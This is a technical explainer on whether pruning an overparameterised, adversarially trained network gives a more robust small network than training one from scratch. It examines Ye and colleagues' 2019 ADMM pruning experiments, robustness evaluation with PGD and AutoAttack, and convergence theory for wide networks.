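# Overparameterisation and robustness: why pruning a larger network can give a more robust small one

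## The claim and the terms it uses

A neural network is a function whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called its parameters. Training changes the parameters a little at a time until the function gives the right output on a collection of examples. An engineer can get a small network in two ways. The first is training from scratch, which means choosing the final size (the target size) and training a network of that size from random starting values. The second is to train a larger network, called the parent, and then delete most of its parameters. This deletion is called pruning, and it produces the pruned network.

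The claim is that a pruned network withstands adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause a mistake, better than a network of the same size trained from scratch, and that overparameterisation is the reason. Several experiments suggest that the two kinds of network differ in this respect. Overparameterisation means that the larger network, before pruning, has more parameters than it needs to fit its training data, and the claim is that the surplus helps training. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, offered roughly this explanation for their own results, as a "possible benefit". In their account, large networks converge well, while small ones often stall at saddle points, where the slope that guides training vanishes although better settings exist. Pruned networks could be more robust even if overparameterisation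 is not the reason.

Adversarial training, the standard defence, trains a network on altered inputs and works best in big networks. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, observed that the best performers are often very large models from industrial laboratories with large computing budgets. Many devices have no room for such models, which is why the claim is of practical interest. Han, Tran and colleagues (2015), in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, calculated that a network with a billion connections, run twenty times a second, would draw 12.8 watts for memory access alone. Microcontrollers often run on milliwatts, according to *The Weight of a Bit* (2026), so developers must compress a model heavily before they can install it.

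*From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* (2025) cites research in which adversarial inputs made on powerful computers also fooled models on cheap boards such as the Raspberry Pi. According to a survey summarised in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), adversarial training remains an option for microcontrollers too weak for heavier protections such as encrypted connections. Robustness depends on more than model size, however. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) rebalanced model size against the amount of training data and got slightly more robustness than the previous best method from a model a third as large, using the same training compute.

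### Parameters to spare

Most parameters are weights. In a fully connected layer, each neuron multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The width of a layer is its number of neurons, or its number of filters in the convolutional layers common in image networks. One of the networks that Han and colleagues pruned classifies images of handwritten digits. It has 784 input pixels, hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons, and 10 outputs, so it has 784 × 300 + 300 × 100 + 100 × 10 = 266,200 weights. Doubling the width of both hidden layers more than doubles the number of weights, to 592,400, because the weights between the hidden layers quadruple while the rest double. Papers on pruning use both width and parameter count to measure network size.

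A network is overparameterised when it could fit its training data with fewer parameters. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed how large the surplus can be in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced the labels in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images, with random ones. A network with 1,649,402 parameters still reached 100% accuracy on the training images. Its accuracy on new images was 9.78%, no better than guessing, so it had memorised the labels. They also proved that a two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* parameters can represent any labelling of *n* points with *d* coordinates each. For CIFAR-10, where each image has 3,072 coordinates, that is 103,072 parameters, about a sixteenth of what their network had.

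Such counts don't show whether training will find a solution that the network can represent. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) notes that an algorithm may reach far fewer models than the architecture could express. Whether a network is overparameterised also depends on the task. Adversarial training requires correct answers throughout a small region around each training image, which appears to take more capacity, so the same network can be overparameterised for ordinary training but too small for adversarial training.

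### Pruning

Han and colleagues popularised a three-step procedure. The first step trains the parent in the ordinary way. The second, magnitude pruning, removes every weight whose absolute value falls below a threshold, on the assumption that weights near zero matter least. The third, fine-tuning, trains the surviving weights further, starting from the values they already have. The procedure cut AlexNet, an image classifier, from 61 million parameters to 6.7 million with no loss of accuracy. Much of this reduction depended on fine-tuning. Accuracy began to fall once a third of the connections remained if the network was not fine-tuned, but fine-tuning and several rounds of removal delayed the fall until about a tenth remained. AlexNet took 75 hours to train and the pruned version another 173 hours to retrain, so a fair comparison with training from scratch has to allow for the extra training.

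The choice of weights can be written as a mask, a list *m* of zeros and ones with one entry per parameter. Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial pruning*, a survey and benchmark of 26 methods, state the problem this way. With *p* parameters and a sparsity *s* (the share to remove), the mask may keep *k* = ⌊*p*(1 − *s*)⌋ of them, and the best mask solves

$$\min_{m \in \{0,1\}^p,\; \|m\|_0 \le k} \; \sum_i L(\theta \odot m,\, x_i,\, y_i)$$

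where θ is the list of parameters, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, ‖*m*‖₀ counts the ones in the mask, and *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer on input *x* gets further from the true label *y*. Nobody can search all the masks. A layer with 12 weights already has 924 ways to keep six, which is why practical methods use shortcuts such as magnitude.

Unstructured pruning removes individual weights wherever they lie, while structured pruning removes whole neurons, filters or layers. Both can use magnitude to choose what to remove. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) explains that the structured version adds up the absolute values of the weights in each group and drops the groups with the smallest sums. The table shows each method removing half of the 12 weights in a made-up layer of four neurons with three inputs each.

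| Neuron | Weights in the parent | Sum of absolute values | After unstructured pruning | After structured pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, −0.1, 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.9, 0, 0.4 | 0.9, −0.1, 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.5, −0.2 | 0.9 | 0, 0.5, 0 | removed |
| 3 | −0.7, 0.1, 0.8 | 1.6 | −0.7, 0, 0.8 | −0.7, 0.1, 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.1, −0.6, 0.3 | 1.0 | 0, −0.6, 0 | removed |

Both results keep six weights. Structured pruning removes the fairly large 0.5 and −0.6 because they belong to weak neurons, and keeps two weights of size 0.1 because they belong to strong ones. This leaves an ordinary two-neuron layer that runs faster on any hardware, whereas the scattered zeros from unstructured pruning save little time without special support. Piras and colleagues found that, at equal sparsity, unstructured pruning usually kept more accuracy and robustness.

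The type of pruning also affects what "the same size trained from scratch" means. After structured pruning, the natural comparison is a narrower network with the same shape as the pruned one. After unstructured pruning, it could be a narrow dense network with the same number of weights, or a wide network trained from the start with the same pattern of zeros, and these two may perform differently.

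### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is usually defined as a valid input that lies within a distance ε of a correctly classified input but that the network puts in a different class (Croce and Hein, 2020, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*). The number ε is the perturbation budget. Most image experiments measure distance by the largest change to any pixel (the ℓ∞ distance). On CIFAR-10 the customary budget is 8/255, so each colour value, on its scale from 0 to 255, may change by at most 8. An undefended network can fail almost completely. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a digit classifier to 99.2% accuracy, which fell to 6.4% under a one-step attack with a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

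Their remedy was to write the attacker into the training objective:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y) \Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the change δ within the budget that raises the loss most for the current parameters θ. The outer minimisation is training, which adjusts θ to lower the loss on those altered inputs, averaged over the data distribution 𝒟. If a solution had a loss close to zero, no attack within the budget would succeed. In practice, training reaches only an approximate solution, because neither the maximisation nor the minimisation has a structure that guarantees finding the optimum.

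For the inner half, Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, or PGD, which repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The gradient ∇ₓ*L* gives the direction in which to change each pixel to raise the loss. The attack moves every pixel by a fixed step α in that direction, and the projection Π returns any pixel that has exceeded the budget to its limit. With a step of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, a pixel that starts at 100 can reach 108 after four steps but go no higher, though later steps may lower it again. Each step needs a separate pass through the network, and Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training iteration with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

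### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly when there is no attack. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under a stated attack. When the two appear as a pair, clean accuracy comes first.

A weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein traced failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to its usual loss function, cross-entropy. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss rounds to zero, so PGD can't use it to choose a direction. Multiplying all the output scores by a constant can produce this effect without changing any predictions. Croce and Hein replaced PGD with AutoAttack, which combines four attacks: two versions of PGD that set the step size automatically and use different losses, one that searches for the smallest successful change, and one that needs no gradients.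 They ran it on more than 50 published models, and for 13 of them robust accuracy fell by more than 10% from the reported figure. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, and it has become the accepted one. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 network on the leaderboard that uses AutoAttack scores 93.6/75.28.

Research on pruning was slow to adopt AutoAttack. Piras and colleagues found AutoAttack results for only 9 of the 26 methods they examined. Where they could compare earlier PGD figures with their own AutoAttack results, the PGD figures were 1.7 to 6.4 percentage points higher, though some of the pairs compare slightly different sparsities. Errors of that size matter because some of the gains credited to pruning are only a few points. The errors would cancel if PGD overstated the robustness of the pruned network and the network it is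 compared with by the same amount, but that has to be checked.

Everything so far concerns adversarial robustness, but "robustness" can also refer to two other properties. One is certified robustness, which is established by a proof instead of tested with an attack. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) defines it as a guarantee that the prediction stays constant everywhere within the allowed set of changes. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, explain that attacks can overstate robustness by missing adversarial examples, and proof methods can understate it by failing on safe inputs, so the true figure lies between the two. Exact proofs are feasible only for small networks.

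*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines corruption robustness as average accuracy over ordinary damage, such as noise, blur, fog and compression, with no attacker involved. Its benchmark has 15 types of damage at five levels of severity. A network can do well on average and still do badly in the worst case. In the paper's experiments, a defence that attackers had already defeated still made a network noticeably steadier under common disturbances. A gain on either corrupted images or adversarial inputs is therefore weak evidence about the other.

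### Three comparisons

Papers report three different comparisons as evidence that pruning and robustness go together. Ye and colleagues made all three on the same networks, but many papers make only one.

Comparing the pruned network with a network of the same size trained from scratch directly tests the observation in the claim. If the pruned network is more robust, something about starting from a larger network helped. The comparison doesn't isolate the cause, which could be the surplus parameters, the longer training, or the pattern of connections that pruning selected.

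The pruned network can also be compared with its parent. This helps someone who already has a large model and wants to know how much robustness it would lose by being shrunk, but it does not test the claim. A pruned network may match its parent even though a small network trained from scratch would have done just as well, or it may be less robust than its parent but more robust than any other network of its size. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) reports a related result, in which a network with 80% of its weights removed resisted PGD and a one-step attack better than a dense baseline at nearly every strength tested. The two networks differed in training method as well as size, and the comparison did not include a small network trained from scratch. The result therefore favours that method but provides little evidence about whether a small network needs a large parent.

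A parent-size comparison keeps the target size fixed and varies only the parent, which makes it the most direct test of the proposed cause. If surplus parameters help, a larger parent should give a more robust small network, at least until the surplus is big enough. If parents of very different sizes give the same result, either a modest surplus is enough or the benefit comes from another part of the procedure. The test is imperfect because a larger parent must also be pruned more heavily. Reaching one million weights means removing half the weights from a parent with two million, but about 94% from a parent with 16 million. The effects of a better parent and heavier pruning can offset each other, so equal results alone do not rule out a benefit from size.

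## The 2019 experiments that pruned adversarially trained networks

Ye and colleagues first circulated their paper under the title *Second Rethinking of Network Pruning in the Adversarial Setting*. The first rethinking was a finding by Liu and colleagues that, under ordinary training, a small network trained from scratch does as well as a pruned one of the same shape. Ye and colleagues concluded that this does not hold under adversarial training.

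The researchers had some reason to expect pruning to work badly. They trained VGG-16, a common image classifier, with and without adversarial training, and the adversarially trained versions had fewer of the near-zero weights that magnitude pruning relies on. When they cut filters from an adversarially trained network without further training, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 10%, the level of guessing, in almost every case. They therefore chose a method that pushes the network towards sparsity during adversarial training.

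### Pruning by ADMM

The method is the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), a general technique for optimisation under constraints. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2018), in *A Systematic DNN Weight Pruning Framework using Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers*, had already used it to prune ordinary networks. It gets round an awkward feature of pruning, which is that gradient descent cannot handle a limit on the number of non-zero weights. ADMM keeps two copies of the weights. One copy, θ, can take any values and does the classifying. The other, *z*, must obey the limit. Each round updates both copies and a third quantity, *u*, that records how far apart they are:

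$$\theta \leftarrow \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big] + \frac{\rho}{2}\sum_i \|\theta_i - z_i + u_i\|_2^2$$

$$z_i \leftarrow \Pi_{S_i}(\theta_i + u_i)$$

$$u_i \leftarrow u_i + \theta_i - z_i$$

Here *i* numbers the layers and *Sᵢ* is the set of weights that obey the limit for layer *i*. The first line is ordinary adversarial training plus a quadratic penalty, which pulls θ towards the sparse copy with a strength set by ρ (0.001 in these experiments). The second line projects the weights onto the nearest point that obeys the limit, and this step has an exact solution. For unstructured pruning it keeps the weights with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. For filter pruning it adds up the squares of the weights in each filter and keeps the filters with the largest totals. The third line adds the remaining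 gap to *u*, so a weight that resists gets a harder pull in the next round. (This is the usual scaled form. Ye and colleagues multiply the gap by ρ.)

The made-up layer in the previous section illustrates the penalty's effect. Its four neurons have sums of squares of 0.98, 0.33, 1.14 and 0.46. If the layer may keep two neurons and *u* starts at zero, *z* copies neurons 1 and 3 and has zeros in place of 2 and 4. In the next round, the penalty shrinks the weights of neurons 2 and 4, while the adversarial loss counteracts this wherever smaller weights would raise it. Training can then shift their work to neurons 1 and 3 before any neuron is removed. If the loss counteracts the penalty strongly enough, the sums of squares change and the projection may select a different pair.

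Ye and colleagues ran 30 rounds. At the end θ is only nearly sparse, so a final pruning step is still necessary. Piras and colleagues describe the whole sequence as adversarial training of the parent, ADMM, removal of the smallest weights, and adversarial fine-tuning.

### Networks, attacks and baselines

Ye and colleagues used two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They tested LeNet on both. LeNet is a small network with two convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones. On CIFAR-10 they also tested ResNet-18, an 18-layer network with shortcut connections between layers.

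The experiments used networks with every layer scaled by a width factor of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16. At width 1, the MNIST network has 2 and 4 filters in its convolutional layers and 64 neurons in its hidden fully connected layer. At width 16, it has 32 and 64 filters and 1,024 neurons. The ResNet has about 45,000 parameters at width 1 and about 11.2 million at width 16, where it is the standard ResNet-18. Each doubling of the width roughly quadruples the number of weights, so pruning from width 2 to width 1 removes about 75% of them and pruning from width 16 to width 1 removes about 99.6%.

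The main results come from filter pruning that removes the same share of filters from every layer. A network pruned to width 1 therefore has the same shape as one trained from scratch at width 1, so the two can be compared directly.

The perturbation budget was 0.3 on MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. PGD took 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST and 10 steps of 2/255 on CIFAR-10.

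Ye and colleagues took several steps on CIFAR-10 to avoid a weak baseline, which would have made pruning look good. They started with a large learning rate, as Liu and colleagues had advised, and trained for 300 passes through the data, cutting the rate tenfold after pass 80 and again after pass 150. If the loss was still falling at the end, they doubled the training time.

### Pruned networks against networks trained from scratch

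The table gives clean and robust accuracy in per cent for each target width. A dash marks a parent no larger than the target.

| Network | Target width | From scratch | Parent width 2 | Parent width 4 | Parent width 8 | Parent width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1 | 11.35/11.35 | 11.35/11.35 | 96.22/89.41 | 97.31/92.16 | 96.19/87.79 |
| | 2 | 11.35/11.35 | – | 97.68/91.77 | 98.31/93.93 | 98.07/89.95 |
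| | 4 | 98.15/91.38 | – | – | 98.87/94.27 | 98.87/94.77 |
| | 8 | 98.85/93.51 | – | – | – | 99.01/95.44 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 10.00/10.00 | 50.30/31.33 | 53.30/32.41 | 52.27/31.91 | 51.28/31.30 |
| | 2 | 55.03/33.29 | – | 62.77/34.52 | 62.22/35.42 | 62.10/35.55 |
| | 4 | 65.01/36.30 | – | – | 70.50/37.92 | 70.59/37.93 |
| | 8 | 72.80/37.67 | – | – | – | 71.93/39.00 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 57.16/34.40 | 64.53/37.90 | 64.36/37.78 | 64.52/38.01 | 64.17/37.99 |
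| | 2 | 71.16/42.45 | – | 73.21/43.14 | 73.36/43.17 | 71.80/42.86 |
| | 4 | 77.35/44.99 | – | – | 78.12/45.49 | 78.85/47.19 |
| | 8 | 77.26/47.28 | – | – | – | 81.83/48.00 |

Of the 30 pruned networks, 29 are more robust than a network of the same size trained from scratch, and one is equally robust. The comparisons are not independent, however, because they share parent networks and baselines.

The most striking rows are those where adversarial training from scratch failed completely and accuracy was 11.35%, the share of ones among the MNIST test digits. A network with that score classifies every image as a one, and an attack can't lower the score because the output never changes. The same width-1 network reached 98.25% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy when trained without an adversary, so it was large enough to classify the digits. When pruned from a width-4 network, it reached 96.22%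 clean and 89.41% robust accuracy.

The best of Ye and colleagues' pruned networks reached 92.16% robust accuracy with exactly the same shape as the width 1 network that failed when trained from scratch. Suitable weights therefore exist at width 1, and training from scratch did not find them. This is evidence against Ye and colleagues' own interpretation, which took the failure as a sign that the network lacked the capacity for strong robustness.

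The ResNet, by contrast, does train from scratch at width 1, where it scores 57.16/34.40, against 64.53/37.90 when pruned from width 2. The saddle-point explanation fits the MNIST failures fairly well, but it less obviously explains why a small network that trains without stalling is still 3.5 points less robust.

The benefit is also smaller for larger targets. With a parent twice as wide as the target, the ResNet's gain in robust accuracy over training from scratch is 3.50 points at width 1, then 0.69, 0.50 and 0.72 at widths 2, 4 and 8. An accuracy near 45% measured on 10,000 test images has a standard error of about half a point, so none of the last three gains means much by itself. The pattern is similar for LeNet on CIFAR-10, which gains 21 points at width 1, where training from scratch failed, and between 1.2 and 1.6 points at the other widths.

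### The effect of parent size

The rows of the same table also compare parent networks of different sizes. Ye and colleagues did not analyse this comparison beyond remarking that a parent of width 8 gives the best width-1 network on MNIST.

ResNets pruned to width 1 from parents of width 2, 4, 8 and 16 have robust accuracies of 37.90%, 37.78%, 38.01% and 37.99%. From the width-2 parent to the width-16 parent, the parent's own robust accuracy rises by 6.9 points, from 42.45% to 49.31%, but the pruned network's rises by only 0.1 points. A width-2 parent therefore gives nearly all of the benefit. That parent may not be overparameterised for this task, since the robust accuracy of networks trained from scratch keeps rising up to width 16, which suggests that the narrower ones lacked capacity.

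The row for target width 4 is an exception. The parent of width 16 gives 47.19% and the one of width 8 gives 45.49%, a 1.7-point difference in the direction the overparameterisation account predicts. At target width 2, the three parents are within about 0.3 points of each other, and the largest gives the worst result.

In the MNIST experiments, the parent network had both a minimum workable size and a best size. The width-2 parent failed to train, and so did the network pruned from it, so the parent evidently must have learned the task as well as having more parameters than the target. With larger parents, the networks pruned to width 1 reached robust accuracies of 89.41% from width 4, 92.16% from width 8 and 87.79% from width 16, even though the width-16 parent was the most robust of the three before pruning.

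Heavier pruning could explain the drop, and a result in the paper's supplement supports this. Ye and colleagues repeated the ResNet experiment with a cruder procedure, pruning the finished parent without ADMM and then retraining what was left. Going from width 2 to width 1, this gave 64.39/38.05, as good as ADMM. Going from width 16 to width 1, it gave only 60.26/36.18, against 64.17/37.99 with ADMM. The larger parent led to a worse result under the cruder procedure, presumably because so much had to be removed at once. The flat row for ADMM may therefore reflect both a gain from a better parent and a loss from heavier pruning. For this network at this size, it rules out only a net benefit from a parent wider than 2.

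Results in the same supplement weaken the comparison with training from scratch. Ye and colleagues describe the crude procedure's results as consistent with their main finding, but 2 of its 10 networks are less robust than their counterparts trained from scratch. One of these, pruned from width 16 to width 8, scored 46.4%, compared with 47.28% for the network trained at width 8. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format as MNIST, the crude procedure failed at high pruning rates. So did a version that pruned during training but replaced ADMM with a simpler gradient method. ADMM gave good results in the same training time, so part of the advantage in the main table comes from the pruning method rather than the parent network.

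### Inherited starting values

Frankle and Carbin had proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis for ordinary training. It holds that a large network contains a small subnetwork (a "winning ticket") that can match the full network when trained alone from the same initial weights it had in the large network. If this fully explained the benefit of pruning, the large network would matter only as a source of good starting values.

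Ye and colleagues tested the lottery ticket hypothesis on MNIST by giving a small network starting weights from a larger one and training it adversarially, without pruning. Six of the ten size combinations stayed at 11.35% accuracy, including all four at width 1. They concluded that a small network trained from scratch cannot become both robust and accurate, even with inherited starting weights, and that the hypothesis does not cover pruning in the adversarial setting.

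Their results are less clear-cut than that. The table compares the four combinations that trained, and one that did not, with the other two methods.

| Source width → target width | From scratch | Inherited starting values | Pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 → 2 | 11.35/11.35 | 97.36/90.19 | 98.31/93.93 |
| 16 → 2 | 11.35/11.35 | 11.35/11.35 | 98.07/89.95 |
| 8 → 4 | 98.15/91.38 | 98.64/94.66 | 98.87/94.27 |
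| 16 → 4 | 98.15/91.38 | 98.42/91.63 | 98.87/94.77 |
| 16 → 8 | 98.85/93.51 | 98.96/95.49 | 99.01/95.44 |

The first row contradicts the flat conclusion. A width-2 network, which failed when trained from scratch, reached 97.36/90.19 with starting values from a width-8 network and no pruning. In two other rows, inherited values did as well as pruning. Inheritance therefore works sometimes, but pruning works much more reliably, at least once the parent network has been trained.

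Luck in the starting values may account for some of this. Ye and colleagues also trained the width-1 network from scratch with seven ways of drawing starting values and three training algorithms, ten times for each of the 21 combinations. Nineteen combinations averaged 11.35%. The most successful, which drew values from a uniform distribution and used Adam, averaged 78.86/70.47. At least eight of its ten runs must have scored above 11.35%, because with three stuck there, the average clean accuracy could not have exceeded 73.4% even if the other seven were perfect. In the other exception, one run in ten succeeded, and the average of 19.68/19.02 implies that this run scored roughly 95/88. Ye and colleagues describe both exceptions as much worse than pruning, which is true of their averages, but this run was about as robust as the network pruned from width 16.

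Two groups disputed the conclusion about winning tickets within about a year. In *Towards Practical Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Adversarial Training*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2020) reproduced the MNIST failure, in which a small network put every image in one class, and attributed it to the network's limited capacity. They did find winning tickets with VGG-16. On CIFAR-10, a VGG-16 with 80% of its weights removed and the rest reset to their starting values reached 78.07/44.53 under adversarial training, against 77.21/44.78 for the full network.

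Wang, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity*, blamed the way Ye and colleagues pruned, because removing the same share of weights from every layer can turn an already small layer into a bottleneck. Wang and colleagues ranked weights across the whole network and removed them over several rounds. With 80% of its weights removed, their ResNet-18 scored 81.41/48.19, close to the full network's 82.84/49.40. Both groups showed that the failure is not general, but neither showed that inherited values would prevent it in the smallest networks, because both removed individual weights from networks far larger than a width-1 LeNet.

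### Limits of the experiments

The largest gains were in very small networks and may not carry over to larger ones. Wang and colleagues also tried filter pruning, in one step and without ADMM, and compared the pruned network with one of the same shape trained from random weights. Keeping the larger network's weights helped little or not at all. For VGG-16 at a pruning ratio of 90%, the network that kept them scored 69.38/41.20, and the one trained from random weights scored 74.24/42.39.

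The attacks were fairly weak by later standards. For the ADMM method on CIFAR-10, the published robust accuracies under PGD were 1.7 to 5.1 points above those that Piras and colleagues measured with AutoAttack at equal or similar sparsities. That difference is larger than most of the gains from pruning over training from scratch. Their benchmark has no small networks trained from scratch, so it can't show whether the gap between these and pruned networks would remain under AutoAttack.

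Ye and colleagues made two further checks on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner's attack gave accuracies close to those under PGD, with 92.33% for the network pruned from width 8 to width 1. They also attacked the pruned networks with adversarial examples made on other networks. If PGD had been failing because of unusable gradients, these examples might have done more damage than PGD. They did less in eight of nine cases, and in the ninth the difference was under 0.1 percentage points. These results are reassuring for MNIST, but the checks did not cover CIFAR-10, where the gains are smaller.

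For the CIFAR-10 networks, Ye and colleagues reported accuracy at the point in training where the average loss on clean and attacked test images was lowest. Choosing the stopping point on the test set makes the figures somewhat too high. This bias probably affects all the networks, but not necessarily equally, and it alone could produce a difference of half a percentage point between them.

The main tables also give a single figure for each network and don't show how much it would vary if the training were repeated. Ye and colleagues describe repeating only the experiment on random starting values at width 1, where runs with the same settings ended with clean accuracy anywhere from 11% to about 95%.

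## Why small networks fail to train against an adversary

Adversarial training can leave a small network no more accurate than guessing, as it did with the smallest LeNets in 2019. One possible reason is that the network has too few parameters to represent a robust classifier, which is how Mądry and colleagues explained why their own small networks learned nothing meaningful when trained against PGD. The other, the optimisation account, is that the network has enough parameters but gradient descent fails to find the right values.

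Ye and colleagues based their saddle-point explanation on proofs that gradient descent reaches the lowest possible training loss when a network is wide enough. If width helps in the same way against an attacker, training a large network and shrinking it afterwards makes sense. Pruning found good weights for the smallest LeNet, so we know they exist, and the argument mainly needs evidence about the effect of width.

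Training can reach the lowest possible loss without finding a robust solution. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) proves, in a simplified model of ordinary training, that some weight settings with the lowest possible loss are robust and others are not.

### Convergence in very wide networks

Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, proved one of the simplest results of this kind. Their network has one hidden layer of *m* neurons and computes

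$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}} \sum_{r=1}^{m} a_r \max(0,\, w_r \cdot x)$$

Training adjusts the weights *w* from random starting values, while each *a* is set randomly to +1 or −1 and stays fixed. The loss is the squared error over *n* training examples.

The proof follows the *n* predictions instead of the weights. If *u* is the list of predictions and *y* the list of correct answers, training in very small steps changes the predictions at the rate

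$$\frac{du}{dt} = H(t)\,(y - u), \qquad H_{ij}(t) = (x_i \cdot x_j)\, p_{ij}(t)$$

where *p* is the share of neurons that are active (have a positive weighted sum) on both input *i* and input *j*. Each entry of *H* measures how much correcting the prediction on one example also moves the prediction on another.

If *H* never changed, this would be a linear equation, and the error would shrink exponentially at a rate set by the smallest eigenvalue of *H*. Suppose the network is very wide and there are two training inputs of length 1. If the inputs are at right angles, the smallest eigenvalue is 0.5. If they are so similar that their dot product is 0.9, the eigenvalue drops to about 0.11, and the network takes about four times as long to learn different answers for them.

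*H* stays almost constant in a wide network because every prediction is a sum of many small contributions, so each neuron's weights need to move only slightly and few neurons switch between active and inactive. Du and colleagues proved that the training error falls to zero exponentially if no two inputs are parallel and the width is of order *n*⁶/λ⁴, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of *H* at infinite width. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, *n*⁶ alone is about 1.6 × 10²⁸.

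In this theorem, once a network is wide enough, its speed of convergence depends on λ and not on its width. The theorem is therefore a reason to prefer a wide parent to a narrow network, but not a reason to make the parent even wider.

Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018), in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, extended the idea to deep networks, including convolutional networks and ResNets. They showed that the loss surface is almost convex in a region around the random starting point, so gradient descent can't get trapped there. The required width is polynomial in the number of examples, the number of layers and the inverse of the smallest distance between two examples. They acknowledge that their polynomials are large and may not apply directly to practical networks. Ye and colleagues cite this paper, among others, for the benefit of overparameterisation.

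### Convergence with an attacker

An attacker complicates the proof because the training inputs depend on the weights. A tiny change in the weights can change the attack's perturbation a lot, so the loss on the attacked inputs can jump.

Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019) treat adversarial training as a repeated game in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*. In each round, the attacker alters the training inputs and the network takes one gradient step to reduce its loss on them. Near its random start, a wide network is almost linear in its weights, so each round's loss is almost convex and a standard result about repeated games applies. At some point in training, the loss under attack comes within a tolerance τ of the best worst-case loss of any network near that start. For a deep network, the required width grows with the seventh power of 1/τ and the sixteenth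 power of the number of layers, so halving the tolerance multiplies the width by 128 and doubling the depth multiplies it by 65,536.

The guarantee is useful only if the neighbourhood contains a robust network. Gao and colleagues mostly assumed that it does. They proved it for one unusual activation function, the square of the standard ReLU, but the network width their proof requires grows exponentially with the number of input coordinates, which is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image.

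Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, removed the exponential dependence on dimension for two-layer networks with the standard activation. They built a robust function by placing a smooth bump around each training input, then showed that a wide network can imitate this function without moving far from its starting weights. The bumps must not interfere with one another, so the result depends on how well separated the inputs are. If any two inputs are at least a distance *s* apart and the attacker can move each by ρ, the separation is

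$$\gamma = s(s - 2\rho)$$

and the required width is a polynomial in the dimension and in (*n*/τ)^(1/γ). If *s* is 0.5, for example, the exponent 1/γ is 4 with no attacker, 6.7 when ρ is 0.1, and 20 when ρ is 0.2. A larger budget thus calls for a much wider network, which is the direction the optimisation account predicts. These widths are only sufficient, however. None of the theorems shows that a narrower network will fail.

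The theorems also concern training loss under the attack used in training, and a network can resist attacks on its training images without resisting them on new ones. Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, argued that networks whose weights barely move are bound to be fragile. They studied two-layer networks in which each neuron's weights stay within a distance of order 1/√*m* of their starting values. One gradient step is then enough to find a small input change that flips the prediction, and the robust error on new data is at least 90%. This holds for all weights in that neighbourhood, however the network was trained, so adversarial training can't help unless it moves the weights further. In their experiments, robust accuracy rose when they allowed this.

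Wang and colleagues concluded that the assumption Gao and colleagues relied on may be false. Their proof doesn't rule out the result of Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues, who allow larger movements, of order 1/*m*^(1/6) on the same scale. The proof also applies only to widths between roughly *d*^2.4 and exp(*d*^0.24), where *d* is the number of input coordinates. If the unstated constants are close to 1, no width qualifies until *d* reaches about three million.

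The networks that Ye and colleagues pruned are far from any of these conditions. Their widest LeNet for MNIST has 32 filters in its first layer, and there are 60,000 training images. The theory makes it plausible that width helps, but it doesn't establish whether width 16 is enough or why width 1 fails. Theory for very small networks is scarce. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) studies a network with two hidden neurons and proves that gradient descent approaches a robust solution, but slowly, so a small network that looks stuck may only be training slowly.

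### The pull of a constant answer

In *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) studied the failure by analysing how the size of the perturbation budget changes the loss surface. They proved that a large enough budget makes all-zero weights the best solution for a linear classifier, which then gives every input the same answer.

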